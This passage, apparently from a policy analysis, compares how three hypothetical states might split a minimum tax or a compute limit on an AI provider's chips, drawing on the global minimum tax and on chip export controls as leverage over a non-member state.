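In the second case, the first option overcharges the company by a third. The company will complain, and C may retaliate if A and B refuse to give way. A treaty would solve the problem, but C has little reason to sign one while it is collecting $19.5 million. Relief for the overlap would cost A and B $10.2 million, almost half of their $20.7 million, and would encourage C to claim more at their expense. They could reduce that risk by capping relief at the amount the common key would assign to C.

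The minimum tax's backstop, by contrast, counts only the employees and assets in countries that apply the rule, so those countries' shares always add up to 100%. If C stayed out of a levy with this key, A's share would rise from 58.3% to 75.4% and B's from 21.7% to 24.6%. The company would owe the same total, but C's share of the proceeds would go to the members, which gives C a reason to join.

The minimum tax has not bound the United States, the largest home state. In January 2026 the countries behind the tax agreed on a "side-by-side" package that exempts groups with American parents from the backstop, while PwC notes that EU groups remain fully in scope. The United States had enough bargaining power to get an exemption without joining, and it would have at least as much in talks on compute.

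Under a limit, the incentive to join disappears, because an outsider has no allowance to exceed. Relief would make this worse, because if A stopped counting chips that C also counted, those chips would no longer count towards any limit. Members could instead count every chip in their own territory, plus any that companies based there run in non-member states. With C outside, A would count 180,000 of the provider's chips and B 120,000, so every chip would be counted exactly once.

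That rule still misses chips in C that belong to C's own companies, and the provider could escape part of it by moving its headquarters there. To cover these cases, members would need leverage over C itself. Delpeuch and colleagues mention defensive measures and conditional market access as possible ways to bring reluctant states into a tax agreement. For compute, the obvious thing to make conditional is the supply of chips. States that control the export of advanced chips could require a buyer's government to accept the count before they approve a large shipment. This would put most of the power in the hands of a few governments, above all the American one, and it would work only while outsiders could not get comparable chips elsewhere.
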